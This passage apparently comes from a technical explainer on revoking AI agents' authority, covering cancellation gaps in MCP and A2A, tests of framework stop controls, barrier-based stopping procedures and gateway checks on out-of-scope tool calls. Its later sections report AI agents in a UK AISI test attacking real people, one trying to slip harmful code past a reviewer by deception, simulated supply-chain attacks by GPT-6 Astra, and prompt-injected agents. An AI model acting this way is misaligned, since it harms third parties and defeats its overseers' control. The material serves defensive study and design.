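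If an operator hands over by activating the new version and then disabling the old one, a crash between the two steps leaves both versions able to act. Zhu and Wang therefore require the ledger to do both steps in a single transaction, which either happens completely or not at all.

Copies can also combine permissions in ways no grant allowed. One copy might keep the permission to read the traveller's mail and another the permission to post on websites. Each copy stays within its limits, but together they could publish her mail. Under Zhu and Wang's design, a single valid grant has to permit the complete action, including where the data came from and where it is going.

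Restoring an old version of an agent can accidentally undo a revocation. On Monday, version 1 of the travel agent is allowed to read the traveller's mail. On Tuesday she withdraws that permission, and the operator installs version 2, which is allowed to read only her calendar. Version 2 keeps crashing, so on Thursday the operator restores Monday's backup. The restored files are identical to the ones approved on Monday, so a gateway that recognises agents by a code computed from their files could apply the old approval and let the agent read her mail again. The danger is greater if the backup includes the gateway's own records, because restoring them would erase Tuesday's revocation.

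Zhu and Wang treat the restored agent as a new version with old code. It gets a new number, and its parent is version 2, the one it replaces. It can receive at most the authority that version 2 still had, which was access to the calendar but not the mail. It also needs new approval from someone the proposer of the change does not control, since an agent could otherwise approve its own successor. If the traveller has revoked version 2 altogether, the restored agent cannot inherit any authority from it and needs a new grant.

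The guarantee depends on keeping the ledger out of the agent's reach and sending every protected action through a gateway that checks the ledger. Zhu and Wang's prototype made all 32 expected decisions in each of two test arrangements. It did so again when connected to modified agents from two public projects, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code. But the prototype does not authenticate the programs that send it requests or verify public-key signatures, so the tests support the rules but do not show that they resist forgery.

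A principal can test for the simplest version of this problem in her revocation drill. After revoking the test grant, she asks the operator to restore the agent from a backup made before the revocation, then checks whether the calendar still refuses the agent's calls.

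## Checking that the agent's actions have stopped

When the calendar rejects the travel agent's calls, the traveller can be fairly sure that the calendar no longer accepts the token, but actions the agent has already requested may still be pending. A gateway checks the token when a request arrives, but many services carry out requests later without checking it again.

### Work that outlives its token

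Suppose the traveller revokes the travel agent's grant at 12:01. During the previous half hour, while the grant was valid, the agent did four things:

- It put a request for a $180 room in a hotel chain's booking queue.
- It set up a scheduled job on an airline's website, which will rebook her flight at 7:00 the next morning if the fare has fallen.
- It reserved a rental car. The reservation turns into a purchase at 18:00 unless someone cancels it.
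- It prepared a $420 payment to a tour operator. The payment company has set the money aside, and the operator can collect it within seven days.

If none of these services checks the token again, the traveller could have a room, a new flight, a car and a tour by the end of the week, even though every gateway refused the token from 12:01.

Zhu and Wang begin their paper on long-running agents with a similar case. The server that runs the task accepts the cancellation, the issuer revokes the token, and the agent's process exits. Checks of all three correctly report success, but a queue had accepted a message before the shutdown, and a program on another machine uses that message to turn a reservation into a binding commitment.

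Zhu and Wang use the term "carrier" for anything that can preserve authority or pass it on in this way. Besides queues and reservations, their examples include timers, automatic retries, credentials obtained with the revoked one, and webhooks (calls one service makes to another when an event occurs). Emptying every queue would be too crude, because the same queue may hold other people's bookings.

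### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

The travel agent's software can try to cancel the pending work. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools, a server may respond to a slow tool call with a task number instead of a result. The agent's software, called the client, then uses that number to check the task's status periodically, and can also use it to request cancellation.

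Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a draft specification as it stood in June 2026, requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation request but not to stop the work. The task's status may remain "working" after the acknowledgement, and it may end as "completed" if the work finishes first. A final status of "cancelled" means only that the task ended before completion, so a task to book three rooms could presumably end as "cancelled" with two rooms booked.

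The draft also lets the client delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation, without asking for the status again. If the client does this, it and any principal who relies on it may never find out whether the booking went through.

The separate Model Context Protocol draft on cancelling single requests has a similar gap. Under the draft, the server should stop processing when it receives a cancellation notice, but it may ignore the notice if it has already finished or if the request cannot be cancelled. The client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled, so it could miss the confirmation of a purchase.

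Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that agents use to give each other tasks. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (version 0.2.1) describes agents as potentially opaque and lets them work together without access to each other's internal state. A travel agent that has delegated a task to another company's hotel agent therefore cannot look into that agent's queue. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the A2A cancellation request, tells developers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation, but the hotel agent could stop sending updates and still book the room.

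These rules are reasonable for protocols that have to work with many kinds of services. No server can recall an email that has already left, so if a standard required servers to guarantee a complete stop, some could not keep that guarantee. It is a mistake, though, to present an acknowledgement to the principal as evidence that the agent's actions have stopped.

### Khan's tests of stop controls

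Most developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies common functions such as pausing for approval and cancelling a run. One might expect these controls to be stricter than a cancellation request to another company, since they act on the developer's own program. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks against four promises that users would reasonably infer from the names and documentation of the controls:

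- While a run waits for a human's approval, none of its actions that require approval takes effect.
- An action that the human rejects never takes effect.
- When a run resumes after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
- After the framework reports that a run is cancelled or has timed out, none of its further actions takes effect.

Khan wrote a small workflow for each test and left out the language model, so that the result depended only on the framework. Each workflow wrote a log entry when a real tool's action would have become irreversible. None of the frameworks met all the guarantees that applied to it.

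| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Action repeated after a pause | Action after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread |
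| CrewAI | It has no approval gate before actions | No result | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters most for someone trying to stop an agent. In Python, a framework can interrupt a tool written to allow interruption, but a tool on a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) may keep running after the framework reports the cancellation. When Khan ran the same kind of tool in an interruptible form in three of the Python frameworks, cancellation worked. Neither a principal nor an administrator who only presses the button can see this difference from outside.

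The first column shows a failure that occurs in all five frameworks with an approval gate when an agent does several things at once. Suppose one branch of the travel agent's current step asks the traveller to approve a trip while a parallel branch pays for the flight. The framework suspends only the branch that asked. The payment goes through while she reads the request, so rejecting the trip doesn't stop it. Answering faster wouldn't help, because the payment happens before the framework can receive her answer.

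An approval request's position in the workflow determines which actions it stops. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the request in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own path did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions due in a later step. At least in LangGraph, a developer can prevent sensitive actions from taking effect before approval by putting each one after its own approval request.

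### How often models triggered the approval failure

Khan next connected four language models to LangGraph and had each model attempt three tasks 100 times each. In earlier tests, these tasks had produced the risky plan, in which the model requests a sensitive action in the same turn as other tool calls.

An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of them, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. The DeepSeek model never produced the risky plan. Whenever another model did, the action took effect before the human decided. This was almost certain in advance, because Khan's workflow put the approval request on one branch and the sensitive action on another. The tests therefore measure how often the models made such plans for these tasks, and they confirm that the failure occurs with real models.

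The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower than 215 in 1,200. Khan also examined two models on τ-bench, a public collection of customer service tasks written by others. The models usually looked up information in parallel and made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with a sensitive call also contained a harmless lookup, the combination used in the main test. However, GPT-4o requested two or more sensitive actions together in 9 of its 52 turns with a sensitive call. The models' habits therefore provide some protection, but a developer cannot rely on them when a task calls for two changes at once, such as refunding a customer and sending a message about it.

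### An external gate for actions

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a program outside the framework that every tool must ask before it acts. The tool submits the identity of the run and a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action. SoundGate then applies these rules:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action, even if a leftover thread submits it much later.
2. If it has already released an action with this key in this run, it refuses the repetition.
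3. If a human has rejected the action, it refuses it again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a human decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action, and only then does the tool act.

With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. Khan reports that it also blocked every violation measured in the six frameworks and still let legitimate actions through. SoundGate did not repair the frameworks, whose branches kept running in parallel, but it held the payments those branches attempted.

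The result depends on every action passing through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, its actions bypass the gate and nobody gets a warning. Khan therefore had the operating system block all network connections from the tools except those to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the internet. Tools that act by writing shared files need additional restrictions, because blocking the network does not affect them.

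SoundGate cannot call back an action it has already released, such as a payment request on its way to a bank. It also cannot stop the car reservation, which is now in the rental firm's computer and will become a purchase without any further tool call. To stop a purchase like this, the revocation has to take effect at the firm.

### Zhu and Wang's stopping procedure

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that covers every system where an effect could still occur. It has five steps.

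1. The issuer retires the grant. From then on, nobody can use it to create, extend or pass on authority. In the same transaction, the issuer fixes a list of the systems that could still act on the grant and a list of the messages that agents have already sent under it.
2. Each listed system that can commit an effect installs a barrier, a permanent rule that refuses any further action relying on the retired grant. The system has to apply the rule at the last point where it still makes a decision. For a rental car, that is just before the purchase, not when the reservation arrives.
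3. Each system then searches for pending work that relies on the grant. It has to search after installing the barrier, since new work could otherwise slip in behind the search. Work may continue only if it formally moves to another grant that is sufficient without the retired one.
4. The systems account for messages in transit. Every message has its own number, and for each one sent there must be exactly one record that the recipient accepted it, that a barrier refused it or that it expired.
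5. Each system signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports into one result.

The fourth step is necessary because accurate reports can still miss a message. A travel agent's server may report that it has nothing left to send just after sending a booking request, and a hotel's server may report that it has received nothing just before the request arrives. Neither report would include the request. Zhu and Wang compare individual message numbers rather than totals, because a lost message and a duplicate of another one would cancel out in the totals.

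In the traveller's case, the issuer retires the grant at 12:01:00. The hotel chain processes the agent's queued request at 12:01:02 and books the $180 room, then installs its barrier at 12:01:04. The booking does not break the rules because it came before the barrier, but the chain has to issue a receipt that identifies the booking and proves this order. The airline installs its barrier at 12:01:03, so the scheduled job will fail when it tries to rebook the flight at 7:00.

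The $420 for the tour is less obvious. If the payment company makes no further decision before the operator collects the money, the payment already counts as accepted, so the barrier cannot stop it and the company has to list it in a receipt. If the company makes a decision at collection, the barrier applies there and the collection fails.

The verifier has three possible results:

- **Quiescent** means that every listed system has a barrier, that all pending work and messages have a recorded end, and that every action accepted before a barrier has a receipt.
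- **Not quiescent** means that there is evidence of work that can still act, or of an action that a system accepted after installing its barrier.
- **Indeterminate** means that evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, without any proof that work is still active.

If the car rental firm does not reply, the result is indeterminate, and it stays that way because Zhu and Wang do not count silence as success, however long it lasts. If the firm replies that the reservation is still open and no barrier exists, the result is not quiescent. If it cancels the reservation, installs a barrier and confirms both, the result can become quiescent.

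A quiescent result means only that the listed systems will accept nothing more under the traveller's retired grant. The hotel agent may still be working on the conference organiser's bookings, and the tour operator may still collect the $420.

The suitable barrier depends on where the work is waiting. Zhu and Wang set out requirements for common cases, summarised here.

| Where the work is | What has to happen there | What leaves the result open |
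|---|---|---|
| A task on an MCP server | The tool refuses the retired grant, and the server gives a final status and accounts for further tasks | The server has only acknowledged the cancellation |
| A task delegated through A2A | The other agent confirms that the task has ended or that a barrier refused it, and lists what it delegated further | It does not support cancellation or has no such list |
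| The issuer | It revokes the token and every credential derived from it | Someone may have obtained a credential it has no record of |
| A queue or scheduled job | It refuses entries made under the retired grant and accounts for all those it accepted | A forgotten job, or a gap in the records |
| A reservation or prepared payment | The service checks the grant at the moment of commitment | Nobody can tell whether the commitment happened |

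### Tests with late effects

Zhu and Wang tested their rules with a program that schedules an action before anyone tries to stop it. Five of the 17 test cases differed only in how someone tried to stop the action. Each time, the program acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway, as a server under MCP or A2A might.

The action took effect in the two cases where the researchers relied on the cancellation alone, and in the one case where they also retired the grant but installed no barrier. In the remaining two cases, they retired the grant and installed a barrier, which blocked the action. The program scheduled the action and acknowledged the cancellation in the same order every time, so the barrier explains the difference.

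Barriers also held after a restart and against a program that had loaded the records before the revocation. That program had to read the current records before it could act, so it could not rely on its old copy. Two further cases, which omitted a barrier or included a service that revealed nothing about its state, ended as indeterminate.

All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified beforehand. A second program, which shared no code with the first, reached the same results from the records. It also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a mistake, even though they had recalculated the checksums to match.

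The whole test ran locally. The "effects" were entries in a file, and the researchers did not connect any real booking service, MCP server or payment company. The test therefore supports the logic of the procedure but does not show how many companies could carry it out.

### Services that reveal nothing

Some services offer no barrier, no list of pending work, no reliable expiry and no final receipt. Zhu and Wang argue that no procedure can certify a complete stop if any such service could act.

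Suppose a car rental firm gives a verifier the same replies whether it has deleted the reservation or will still charge the traveller at 18:00. Declaring the work "finished" or "unfinished" would each be wrong in one of these cases, so "indeterminate" is the only result that is never false.

The principal can sometimes stop the effect at another system that she controls. The traveller could ask her bank to block the card that the rental firm has on file. This would prevent an automatic charge at 18:00, but it would not cancel the reservation, and the firm might still claim the money. She has no comparable remedy if the opaque service holds her passport details and has an instruction to send them on.

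Before giving an agent access to a service, a principal who needs to be able to stop a purchase should ask whether the service checks the grant again before completing it. If it doesn't, she could require her own approval for each purchase or give the agent a payment card with a low limit.

### Six stages from the issuer's record to the effect

Even a service with a good barrier must first receive the revocation. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, by Liu and colleagues, divides the revocation process into six stages, C0 to C5.

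| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has placed a signed message about it in a queue |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the message |
| C4 | Every gateway concerned has changed its own records to refuse the token and has sent a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through any of these gateways during a stated period |

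The receiver in this scheme is a server that passes revocations on to several gateways. Liu and colleagues call a revocation complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. C1 to C3 help find where a message got stuck, but they do not show whether any gateway has begun to refuse the token.

The proof compares two cases with identical records up to C3. In one, the receiver passes the message on and every gateway refuses the agent. In the other, the connection between the receiver and one gateway fails, and that gateway lets one of the agent's calls through. Anyone who sees only the first four stages has to give the same answer in both cases, so a confident answer of "complete" will sometimes be false. The argument resembles Zhu and Wang's about opaque services, but here the missing evidence exists and the system only has to collect it from the gateways.

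Checking that an agent's actions have stopped requires evidence from the place where the effect would occur. A gateway's log may show that it refused a payment request, while the bank's records show that the payment went through by another route. A gateway with out-of-date revocation data also won't log an error when it accepts a revoked token, because it has no record that the token is invalid.

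### The 16-host experiment

A test by Liu and colleagues, run on 16 rented cloud servers, shows the difference between C3 and C4. They cut one of two receivers off from its four gateways. Each revocation began with a real logout at Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server, which sent a signed event to both receivers.

The researchers used a firewall rule on that receiver's machine to make the cut. Everything else still worked. The receiver could accept events, test calls could reach the gateways, and the gateways could reach the file store and database behind them. A general breakdown would have stopped the test calls too, and the researchers would have learned nothing about revocation.

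When the messages arrived normally, the gateways refused all 225 test calls. Under the fault, 112 of them took effect in each of the 30 repetitions, although the affected receiver had acknowledged and stored the revocation. The researchers checked the file store and the database instead of relying on the gateways' responses, and found a total of 1,680 files and 1,680 database entries that the revocation should have prevented.

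After the researchers removed the firewall rule, the four gateways sent their receipts and refused every call. A second run on a separately built set of servers gave the same figures, so the result did not depend on one faulty machine.

Keycloak could not retry the failed delivery because it had received an acknowledgement and marked the event as delivered. Liu and colleagues conclude that either a missing gateway receipt has to trigger the repair, or the sender has to treat an event as pending until the gateways confirm it. Alternatively, the gateways could read the revocation from an independent source.

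### A live agent under the same fault

The 225 calls were fixed in advance, but a real agent can react to a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the agent from MCPMark, a collection of tasks that involve files and databases. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini and attempted ten tasks, twice under each condition. The researchers revoked its authority after its first tool call finished but before it received the result.

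Under normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls across 17 of the 20 runs, and the gateways refused all of them. In the other three runs it made no further calls, so those runs did not test the revocation. Under the fault, it made 344 more calls across 18 of the 20 runs. All 344 went through, and 145 of them, in 16 runs, changed a file or a database.

The two call counts differ because the agent gave up soon after a refusal. It then made fewer than two further calls per run on average, compared with about 19 when the calls succeeded. A principal cannot tell whether the revocation worked from the number of calls the agent makes afterwards, because an agent that stops making calls may have been refused or may have finished its task.

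The researchers caused the fault deliberately here too, so these figures are not failure rates for systems in use either.

### Deciding when the revocation is complete

Liu and colleagues also built a program that checks whether a revocation is complete. Before it starts, the operator specifies the gateways, the calls to watch and the length of the observation period. The program marks the revocation complete only when every gateway has sent a receipt, every watched call has a result, the observation period has ended, and no call has succeeded. A successful call remains a violation even if a receipt arrives later.

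The researchers compared this rule with two simpler ones in eight test situations, only one of which was a complete revocation. The rule that relied on the receiver's storage of the message (C3) declared all eight complete, so it was wrong seven times. The one that relied on the gateways' receipts (C4) was wrong five times. In three of those five, a forbidden action had been attempted successfully or had taken effect. In the other two, the observation period was still running or information about effects was missing. The full rule made no mistakes, but its developers had also designed the test situations.

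Collecting this evidence seems fast enough to be practical. On a single computer, recording the receipts of 1,024 gateways took about 3.8 seconds, and evaluating them took less than a hundredth of a second. Storing the results of 10,000 calls took about ten seconds. A large operator would need faster storage, but a principal loses little by waiting a few seconds for a reliable answer.

The program's answer is valid only for the gateways, calls and period that the operator specified. If the operator watches for ten minutes, the answer does not cover the airline's scheduled job at 7:00 the next morning. Zhu and Wang's procedure would find that job, because it requires a list of pending work, but they have not tried it on real services. The two methods are complementary because an inventory with barriers covers work that will run later, while observation can reveal a gateway that still accepts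 the token when it should refuse it.

If the agent makes no calls during the ten minutes of observation, the absence of effects is weak evidence that the revocation worked. Someone should send a harmless call with the revoked token through each gateway, as in the revocation drill, and check both the gateway's reply and the system behind it.

### What the principal should receive

When the traveller presses "revoke", the issuer can immediately confirm that it has recorded her decision. It should tell her this in those words and add that the agent may still be able to act. It should not display "access revoked" until it has evidence from the gateways and from the systems where the agent's actions take effect.

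That evidence should arrive as a completion report. In the traveller's case, the report at 12:15 might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grant | The travel agent's grant and the grants recorded under it, retired at 12:01:00 |
| Systems that could act on it | Calendar, airline, hotel chain, payment company, car rental firm |
| Barriers confirmed | Calendar at 12:01:01, airline at 12:01:03, hotel chain at 12:01:04, payment company at 12:01:05 |
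| No confirmation | Car rental firm |
| Accepted before the barriers | Tour payment of $420 at 11:50, hotel room for $180 at 12:01:02 |
| Pending work | The airline will refuse the rebooking at 7:00; the state of the car reservation is unknown |
| Messages in transit | The four systems that replied have accounted for all of theirs |
| Observation | Test calls through the four gateways from 12:05 to 12:15, all refused; no new bookings or payments in those systems' own records |
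| Result | Indeterminate, because of the car rental firm |

The list of systems is the part of the report most likely to be wrong. Even a complete set of receipts doesn't cover a service missing from the list, so the report should explain where the list came from and name any delegation that the issuer could not trace. The principal should compare the list with her own record of the accounts and payment arrangements she gave the agent.

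Each receipt should be signed and should identify the gateway and the revocation it refers to, so that the agent cannot forge a receipt or reuse an old one. The report, like any other notice about a revocation, also has to reach the principal at an address the agent cannot read.

The report should then list what the revocation did not undo and what the principal can still do about it. The hotel may let the traveller cancel the room for free until midnight. The tour operator may agree not to collect the $420. She has until 18:00 to phone the car rental firm or have her bank block the charge. These deadlines should be at the top of the report, since she can't cancel the room by midnight if she learns about the booking the next day.

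Some effects cannot be undone. If the agent emailed the traveller's passport details to the hotel, neither the issuer nor the mail service can take them back. If it read her calendar, its operator may still have copies in logs or saved conversations. She can ask the operator to delete those copies, but she usually cannot check that it has done so. The report should therefore state which data the agent read and where it sent them, so that she can replace a password, warn a colleague or watch for misuse of her passport number.

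## Out-of-scope tool calls as grounds for revocation

So far, revocation has mostly begun with the traveller's decision. But while she is asleep, the first evidence of trouble may be in the gateway's log. The easiest evidence to collect there is an out-of-scope tool call, which is an attempt to do something the agent's current grant does not permit. Whether the attempt justifies revoking the agent's authority depends on its cause, and the log may be consistent with more than one.

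### Permission, task and intention

Suppose the traveller asks the travel agent to book a flight to a conference in Lisbon, arriving by noon on 12 May. Each of these calls goes wrong in only one way:

- The only suitable flight costs $540. She has told the agent that she will pay up to $600 this time, but the grant still has its limit of $500 per booking. The agent tries to pay $540, which is more than the token permits.
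- The agent reads her calendar for November. The token permits this, and she wouldn't mind, since she gave the agent her calendar so that it could plan around her commitments. But the task, a flight in May, does not need it.
- The agent pays $310 for the cheapest flight that arrives in time, which includes a nine-hour wait overnight. The token permits the payment and the task needs a flight, but she never intended to spend a night in an airport and didn't think to say so.

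Only the $540 payment is an out-of-scope tool call. A gateway can refuse it by rule because the check only compares two numbers, and any gateway with the same grant would give the same result.

The gateway would need a description of the task to compare the call with before it could flag the request for the November calendar. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) partly provides this with a research system that checks tool calls outside the model. Each request must declare a purpose, such as paying a bill, and a policy lists the acceptable purposes for each tool. But the model writes the declaration, so a hijacked agent can name an acceptable purpose. A description that the traveller approved before the agent read anything from outside would be harder to manipulate. However, someone has to write it, and if it is too narrow, the gateway will refuse calls that the task needs.

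No rule could have caught the overnight wait, because nobody had written down that she disliked airports at night. A person or another model would have had to guess it.

Professional testers also leave gaps in the instructions they give agents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. OpenAI, which made one of the models, reports that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated network, but it also gave them access to the live internet without explicitly saying how they could use it, and some of them used it against real people.

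Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an "authority failure", in which an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task. In a "containment failure", the agent defeats a security control. The distinction is useful here because an authority failure may not involve anything the system was set up to forbid.

### Detection at the gateway

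Developers cannot assume that their framework makes any of these checks. Dantuluri and Sundi concluded that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen all execute a hijacked agent's out-of-scope calls under default settings. They tested this in LangGraph with a scripted agent and based their conclusion about CrewAI and AutoGen on the code.

A gateway that does check compares each call with the grant before the tool receives it:

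1. It looks up the tool. If the grant does not include it, the comparison fails.
2. It checks the operation. The travel agent may read appointments but not delete them.
3. It checks the resource, so that permission to read the traveller's calendar does not extend to her colleague's.
4. It checks the arguments, such as the amount and the recipient of a payment.
5. It checks what remains of any budget for money or calls.
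6. If any comparison fails, it refuses the call and records the time, the agent, the attempted call, the failed comparison and the token's identifier.

The identifier lets the issuer find the grant behind the token and any other tokens that depend on that grant. The log should not contain the token itself, because a thief could copy it. AgentCap creates a new short-lived token for each approved request, so a request it refuses at that stage has no token to record. The log entry instead names the agent, the requested permission and the reason for the refusal. The same branch of the program makes the decision and writes the entry, which prevents a refusal from going unrecorded because a developer forgot to log it.

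Refusing an out-of-scope call prevents any harm from that call but leaves its cause in place. If a planted message made the travel agent try to forward the traveller's mail, the agent may still be following the message, and its next call may be one that the token permits. Refusals can also show that an agent is looking for a gap in the rules before it finds one. AgentCap therefore counts every refusal against the agent and withdraws its authority in steps as refusals accumulate. However, it applies the same penalty whatever the cause, so it penalises an agent that misremembers a tool's name as much as one that tries to pay a thief.

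### Permitted calls that serve someone else

A call outside the task is harder to catch when the agent's grant permits it. Suppose a hijacked travel-booking agent pays $480 to a hotel that does not exist. The tool, the operation and the amount all match the grant, so the gateway lets the payment through and the log entry looks like any other booking. If the agent had tried to pay $5,000, the gateway would have refused and the traveller would have lost nothing. A system that counts only refusals would therefore react to the blocked $5,000 payment but not to the $480 theft.

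AgentCap checks where a tool call's arguments came from. Its policy marks the user's instruction and selected data fields as trusted, and text that the agent retrieves as untrusted. If the recipient of a payment appears only in untrusted text, the system refuses the payment even though the agent is allowed to make payments. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections of attacks, AgentDojo (949 cases) and InjecAgent (1,054 cases). Attacks succeeded less often with both models they tried, and none succeeded with GPT-5.4. They ran each condition only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

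The check depends on someone marking the right sources as trusted, which would be difficult for an AI agent that books travel. The traveller rarely types in a hotel's payment details, so the agent takes them from the hotel's page. The gateway refuses honest bookings if the policy treats that page as untrusted, but trusting the page means a thief who controls it can collect the money.

### Innocent and serious causes

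The same refusal can have very different causes. Those in the first five rows of this table are mostly harmless, but those in the last three call for a quick response.

| Cause | Example | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated tool list | The agent calls a tool that the traveller removed from the grant last week | The call fits the earlier grant, and the attempts end once the agent loads the new list |
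| An ambiguous instruction | She writes "clear my Friday", and the agent tries to delete her appointments | The call fits one reading of her words |
| A wrong argument | The agent enters $4,200 for a $420 room | One value is wrong, and the agent corrects it after the refusal |
| An invented tool name | The agent calls a refund tool that does not exist | No server offers a tool of that name |
| A faulty rule | The grant covers bookings but omits a price check that every booking requires | Every agent with the same grant fails at the same point |
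| Injected instructions | A hotel review contains an order to forward her mail | The agent read the review just before the call, and the address appears nowhere else |
| A stolen token | A thief tries to list all her accounts | The agent's own software has no record of making the call |
| An agent pursuing its task beyond its authority | After the gateway refuses a payment, the agent tries to open a credit account in her name | Several different attempts at the same goal follow one refusal |

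Faulty rules are easy to overlook because the agent gets blamed for the refusals they cause. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's policy analysis tool found one in their own banking example, where inconsistent conditions made a permission impossible to obtain. An agent that correctly asked for that permission would have been refused repeatedly until it lost its authority.

An investigator needs more than the gateway's log to recognise most of these causes. One way to detect a stolen token is to compare that log with the calls that the agent's software recorded, but this fails if a thief or the agent can edit the software's records. Detecting an injection requires a record of what the agent read. The signs of different causes also overlap. A wrong account number may be a mistake or an attacker's number. One call to a nonexistent tool means little, but 50 calls to 50 nonexistent tools suggest that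 someone is guessing. The agent's behaviour after a refusal is often more informative than the refused call. An agent that made a mistake tends to correct it or stop, although a patient attacker could do the same to avoid attention.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

The best-documented cases of agents going beyond their task come from tests under unusual conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of the institute's hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

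In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person who reviewed it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

These figures do not measure how often agents do this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, although some agents took out-of-scope actions even with correct instructions. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they were far from independent.

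The incident matters for revocation mainly because the agents already had the access they used. Their actions went beyond what AISI intended, but no network rule forbade them, so a gateway that compared calls with technical permissions would probably have recorded no refusals. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute now plans narrower network access and monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, which would turn part of what it had intended into rules a machine can enforce.

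An agent can also make out-of-scope calls because of mistaken beliefs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's follow-up, notes that the model called the people it was attacking "personas". A central hypothesis is that it took them for simulated characters in the exercise. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A gateway that allowed only the test network's addresses would have blocked such calls whatever the model believed.

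One of the agents in AISI's tests left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. An investigation of an out-of-scope call should therefore also look for any access the agent has created.

### Simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI then built a simulation to see how often other models would do something similar. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's models in 100 invented hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Another language model simulated the computers and people involved, so no real system was at risk. As in July, AISI switched off the filters.

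GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to a software project outside the challenge in 29% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of its runs, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, did so in none. Some runs timed out at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

The instructions listed the networks in scope, and the public internet was not among them. In a further test, the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The most severe behaviour fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Both numbers come from the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, so 26 in 50 overstates how common the behaviour was across all scenarios. The drop supports telling an agent its limits explicitly, and the four remaining cases are a reason to enforce them at a gateway as well.

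The main reason to doubt these results is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes gave this as its reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues think the suspicion may have caused some of the behaviour, but that the stated reason may also have been an excuse. In one case Astra declared a 64-character code fake, claiming it had only 63 characters. Astra also attacked some targets after describing them as probably real, or as out of scope. An agent's explanation for an out-of-scope call is therefore weak evidence of the cause, and revocation decisions should rest on what the agent read and did.

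The two models rank the opposite way in other tests. OpenAI states that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. The results depend so much on the test that the traveller cannot use either set to predict how often her travel agent will exceed its grant while booking hotels.

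### Revoking at once or asking the principal

The main argument for revoking a token at the first out-of-scope call is speed. If the gateway only refuses the call and waits ten minutes for the traveller to answer a message, the travel agent can make 1,200 more calls that the token permits. A thief with a stolen token would have the same ten minutes. Refusing the forbidden call does little to limit the damage, since the permitted calls may be the dangerous ones.

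However, the refusal has already prevented the harm that the gateway could recognise, and the cause may be a mistyped price. Revocation could also leave a trip half booked. Anyone who can email the traveller could hide an instruction in the message that makes her agent attempt a forbidden call. If one attempt were enough for revocation, the sender could shut down her agent without gaining access to it.

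xChk, MacGuire's identity service, shows how a system can ask a human instead.

1. Before acting, the agent's software sends xChk the type of action, its target and its arguments.
2. xChk compares them with the agent's registered grants and answers "allow", "attest" or "forbid". "Attest" means that a human has to approve the action.
3. For an action that needs approval, xChk creates a short-lived session that is valid for exactly that action. It notifies an approver by text message or a chat service, and contacts more people if nobody answers in time.
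4. The approver reviews the action and confirms the decision with a passkey.
5. If the approver agrees, xChk issues a grant for this one action, valid for about 15 minutes, and the agent can try again.

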